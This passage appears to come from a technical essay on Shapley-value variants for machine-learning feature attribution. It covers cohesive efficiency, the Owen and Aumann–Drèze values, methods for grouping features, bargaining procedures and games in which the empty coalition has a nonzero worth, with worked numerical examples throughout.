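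Béal and colleagues prove that no rule can satisfy both cohesive efficiency and additivity when there are two or more players. AND is an example. In the game for output 1, the best total is 1, with the two features in one coalition. In the game for output 0, the pair is worth −1 and each feature alone is worth 0, so the best total is 0, with the features separate. In the sum of the two games, every coalition is worth 0, so cohesive efficiency requires the attributions to sum to 0, while additivity requires them to sum to 1 + 0 = 1.

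As with API, an analyst therefore can't average such scores over the trees of a random forest. Béal and colleagues also show that, with three or more players, every such rule will in some cases give a player less when its marginal contributions rise.

They keep two variants of the Shapley value that do satisfy cohesive efficiency. One is the Shapley value of the cover. It is the only such rule with balanced contributions, which means that one player's departure costs a second player exactly as much as the second's departure would cost the first. The other variant, the efficient egalitarian Shapley value, leaves the original shares in place and splits the gain from reorganising equally:

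share of player i = φ_i(v) + (best total − v(N)) / n.

Among all rules with cohesive efficiency, this one stays closest to the Shapley value.

One of their examples has three players who own parts of a transport network. Their worths are v({1}) = 3, v({2}) = 0, v({3}) = 2, v({1,2}) = 5, v({1,3}) = 3, v({2,3}) = 4 and v(N) = 6. The players can earn a total of 7 if player 1 works alone and players 2 and 3 work together, because the two groups can then ship goods at the same time on separate routes. They can also earn 7 if player 3 works alone and players 1 and 2 work together. The shares below follow from these worths.

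| Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 6 |
| Aumann–Drèze, {1} and {2,3} | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Aumann–Drèze, {1,2} and {3} | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Shapley value of the cover | 3.33 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 7 |
| Efficient egalitarian Shapley value | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

Since two arrangements are equally good, the Aumann–Drèze value depends on an arbitrary choice between them. The two variants avoid that choice.

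The egalitarian variant can give credit to a feature the model never uses, which is a serious drawback for feature attribution. Suppose a model computes XOR from two features and ignores a third. The Shapley values are all 0 and the best total is 2, so the egalitarian variant gives each feature ⅔, including the ignored one. The Shapley value of the cover gives the two XOR features 1 each and the ignored feature 0.

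### Dividing v(N) among given groups

The Owen value keeps efficiency and still takes account of groups. *Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) describes it as a two-step procedure. The groups first play the quotient game, in which each group is a single player and receives its Shapley value. The members of each group then divide that amount in a second game, again by the Shapley value. Averaging marginal contributions over only the joining orders in which each group's members arrive consecutively gives the same result.

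Grouping features solves one problem with duplicates. In the earlier example, adding C, an exact copy of B, lowered A's share from 4.5 to 4. If the analyst puts B and C in one group, A gets 4.5 again, and B and C get 2.25 each.

*Coalition formation and stability* (Magaña and Carreras, 2018) distinguishes the two rules by why players form groups. Under the Aumann–Drèze value, players stop bargaining once their groups exist, whereas under the Owen value they form groups only to bargain from a stronger position, and all of them eventually join the grand coalition. In the glove game, the owners of the two right gloves have a Shapley value of 1/6 each. If they negotiate as a group, the Owen value gives them 1/4 each. With the same groups, the Aumann–Drèze value gives everyone 0, because neither the left glove nor the two right gloves can be sold on their own.

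Features do not gain bargaining power when an analyst groups them, so the analyst needs another reason to do it. One good reason is that the features are exact copies of each other. In a model that needs feature 1 and at least one of features 2 and 3, it is less clear why grouping features 2 and 3 should raise their combined share from ⅓ to ½.

Grouping features also can't help when the problem comes from an interaction between two features. In XOR, the Owen value is 0 for both features whether they form one group or two. Grouping also changes nothing when the groups don't affect each other. In the max example, with features 1 to 4 in one group and 5 to 8 in another, the Shapley, Owen and Aumann–Drèze values are identical, and feature 4 still ranks above feature 8.

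### Grouping features in practice

Grouping features can make explanations more stable. Suppose C is again an exact copy of B. A model that outputs B and a model that outputs 100B − 99C make identical predictions on all real data. When B and C are both one unit above average, marginal completion gives them scores of 1 and 0 in the first model, and 100 and −99 in the second. Scored as a group, they get 1 in both models.

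In *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (2021), Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues prove more generally that marginal and conditional completion give the same quotient game if the groups are statistically independent of one another. The present groups then carry no information about the absent ones, so drawing only from matching data changes nothing. The group scores therefore depend only on the model's behaviour on real data, and two models with almost the same predictions on that data have almost the same group scores.

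To find such groups, Miroshnikov and colleagues cluster features by a measure based on mutual information, which also detects nonlinear dependence. They tested it on seven artificial variables that formed three independent groups, and the method recovered all three. Clustering by correlation missed relations such as a sine curve and a circle, so it split the variables into six groups.

Grouping also saves computation. Twenty features can form about a million coalitions, but five groups can form only 32. For some tree models, even exact Owen values are feasible to compute. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* derives a formula for Shapley values in ensembles of symmetric trees, such as those of the CatBoost library, and extends it to the Owen value.

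A second approach groups features by meaning. Patil and Främling used a random forest to predict who survived the Titanic, and combined ticket price and cabin class into "wealth", and two counts of relatives on board into "family". To score a group, they vary its features, hold the others at their actual values, and divide the resulting range of outputs by the range when every feature varies. This ratio is the group's contextual importance. For an eight-year-old boy in first class, the two counts of relatives score 0.256 and 0.244, and "family" scores 0.498. Class and fare score 0.212 and 0.166, and "wealth" scores 0.388.

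With exact ranges, this score is monotone for any model, because varying more features can't narrow the range. It is not always superadditive. In AND at the input (1, 1), varying either feature moves the output across the full range, 0 to 1, so each feature scores 1 and so does the pair. In OR at the same input, each feature scores 0 and the pair scores 1. Both interactions have the opposite sign from the usual game, because the calculation starts from the complete input instead of the baseline.

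Patil and Främling chose not to compare their scores with Shapley values. They argue that positive and negative influences inside a group can cancel, which would make "family" look unimportant. Their demonstrations on the Titanic data and a dataset of car ratings involve no users, so they don't show whether intermediate coalitions aid explainability, which is the question in the paper's title.

Their proposed axioms also need revision. One requires v(N) to equal the sum of the worths of all coalitions, and another requires the worths of disjoint coalitions to add up to the worth of their union. With three features, the second axiom makes the worths of the smaller coalitions sum to 3v(N), so both axioms can hold only if v(N) is 0.

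Sivill and Flach's method, Shapley Sets, derives the groups from the model. It checks whether v(A ∪ B) equals v(A) + v(B) for two sets of features A and B. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the sets interact, and the algorithm repeatedly halves B to find the features responsible. It ends with groups that don't interact with one another and scores each group by its own worth. The number of checks grows roughly as n log n, far more slowly than the number of coalitions.

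For the model x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), with independent features that average zero, Shapley Sets gives feature 1 a score of 1 and the pair of features 2 and 3 a score of 2. Because the groups don't interact, merging them doesn't change the total. Each group's worth is therefore also its Shapley value in the quotient game, so the scores would be the same whether or not the grand coalition formed.

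The drawback is that a group's single score does not show how the features inside it interact. AND, OR and XOR each become a single group, with scores of 1, 1 and 0, and the zero for XOR hides the same two effects as before. Sivill and Flach acknowledge that a product of three features also gets only one score, and add that the groups vary considerably with the threshold under conditional completion.

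Sivill and Flach tested Shapley Sets on three artificial functions, defining the correct score of each feature as the worth of its whole group. Shapley Sets had an average error of 0, compared with 0.34, 1.14 and 0.54 for the Shapley value. Under that definition, a rule that divides the group's worth among its members, as the Shapley value does, was bound to do worse.

### Why a group's score differs from its members' scores

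A group can score more or less than the sum of its members' separate scores, and an analyst who reports both needs to explain the gap. In the quotient game, the gap is easy to explain with Harsanyi dividends, which the Shapley value splits equally among a coalition's members. A group merged into one player takes one share of each dividend instead of one share per member.

This makes a difference only to dividends that involve at least two members of the group and at least one outsider. The group receives all of a dividend that involves only its members either way, and its share of a dividend that involves a single member and some outsiders is also unchanged. With A, B and the copy C, the only dividend affected is that of all three, which is 3. B and C receive two thirds of it, or 2, as separate players, and half of it, or 1.5, as a group. The difference of 0.5 is the amount that moved from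 A to the copies when C became a separate player.

Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, define a group's score differently, so they find a different cause for the gap between that score and the sum of the members' Shapley values. They count only the joint effects that involve every member of the group, and give the group a share of each effect in proportion to the group's size. If an effect of 5 depends on five words, a group of two of those words gets 2. The members' Shapley values add up to the group's score plus the members' shares of the effects that involve some members but not all.

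This score measures how much the features act as a unit, not how much they matter. In the model x₁ + x₂, the features don't interact, so the pair's score is 0, even though together they raise the output by 2.

The score also depends on how one describes the model. Zheng and colleagues classify joint effects as AND effects, which require all of their features, or OR effects, which require at least one. A two-feature OR model can be described as a single OR effect of 1, which gives the pair a score of 1. It can also be described with AND effects alone, as dividends of 1 for each feature and −1 for the pair, which gives the pair a score of −1. Zheng and colleagues choose the description whose effects have the smallest total size, which here is the single OR effect.

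They use these effects to judge whether a proposed group is natural. One measure, Q, is the share of the effects on the group's members that comes from effects involving the whole group. For small networks trained on formulas with known groups, Q averaged 0.95 for true groups and 0.01 for false ones. In film reviews classified by BERT, it was 0.74 for "mesmerizing performances" and 0.43 for "rivaling blair", which splits the name "Blair Witch". The formula results are convincing because the right answer was known, but the two phrases only illustrate the method.

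### Letting the players bargain

The rules so far impose a division on the players, but game theorists also design procedures in which self-interested players arrive at the Shapley value by themselves. In one simple version, a randomly chosen player proposes a division of v(N). If everyone accepts, the game ends. If anyone refuses, the proposer leaves with his or her solo worth, and the others start again.

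With two players, a player who refuses an offer gets only its solo worth, so the proposer offers exactly that and keeps the rest. Player 1 thus gets v({1,2}) − v({2}) as proposer and v({1}) otherwise. Each player proposes half the time, so player 1's average payoff is its Shapley value.

The same reasoning extends to any number of players. Suppose the procedure gives the Shapley value with one player fewer. If player i proposes, the others will accept their Shapley values in the game without i, which add up to v(N without i). Player i keeps v(N) − v(N without i), the marginal contribution of joining last. Since every player is equally likely to propose, and equally likely to come last in a random joining order, averaging over proposers gives the same result as averaging over joining orders.

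The outcome depends on the proposer wanting the deal. For proposer i, this requires v(N) − v(N without i) to be at least v({i}), both in the full game and in every smaller game that could follow. This condition is called zero-monotonicity. In OR, a proposer would keep 0 by making the deal but can get 1 by leaving, so the players separate and get 1 each. For the farmers, the procedure gives average payoffs of 4, 4 and 5. Their total of 13 is more than the grand coalition's 12. It is less than the best total of 15 because the full group still forms when farmer 1 or 2 proposes.

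Under other rules, the players can reach the highest total. Béal and colleagues report that Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2001) designed a procedure in which the players form the most productive groups in equilibrium and receive the Shapley value of the superadditive cover.

In the procedure of Magaña and Carreras, each player names a coalition to join. A coalition forms only if all its members name it, and they divide its worth according to the Shapley value. Every other player gets the worth of acting alone. The procedure assumes that agreements are binding and that all players accept the Shapley value as the sharing rule. Applied to features, it would group those in AND and give them ½ each, but leave those in OR and XOR separate and give them 1 each.

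With three features, the results become hard to defend as explanations. In the majority vote, two players get ½ each if they leave out the third, but only ⅓ each if all three cooperate. Every pair is therefore stable, and the third player gets 0. As an attribution, this would give no credit to one of three interchangeable features, and nothing in the model would determine which one. Magaña and Carreras also cite a four-player game by Tutić in which no arrangement is stable under the Aumann–Drèze value.

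A preliminary search found no attribution method in which features choose strategies, but the search was too limited to rule one out. Such a method would need to define preferences for the features. The procedures above assume that players prefer a larger share, and nothing in a trained model corresponds to that preference.

### When the empty coalition has a worth

Miroshnikov and colleagues also extend the Shapley value to "non-cooperative" games, but they use the term to mean only that v(∅) is not zero, not that the players stay apart.

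They first replace v(∅) with 0 and apply the usual rule to this adjusted game, ṽ. They then add a correction proportional to the original v(∅):

extended share of player i = h_i(ṽ) + γ_i × v(∅),

where h is any linear rule and γ_i is a constant that depends on the set of players. They prove that every linear extension has this form. The constants are still open, but one further requirement settles them: if every coalition, including the empty one, has the same worth, all players must get 0. For the Shapley value this makes γ_i equal to −1/n, so the shares add up to v(N) − v(∅).

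Adding 10 to every output of OR gives v(∅) = 10 and a worth of 11 for each feature and for the pair. With v(∅) set to 0, the Shapley values are 5.5 each. The correction subtracts 10/2 = 5 from each, which leaves ½ each, as in the original OR. Adding 10 doesn't change the interaction, which is −1, so after the baseline of 10 is subtracted, the features are still worth more separately than as a pair.
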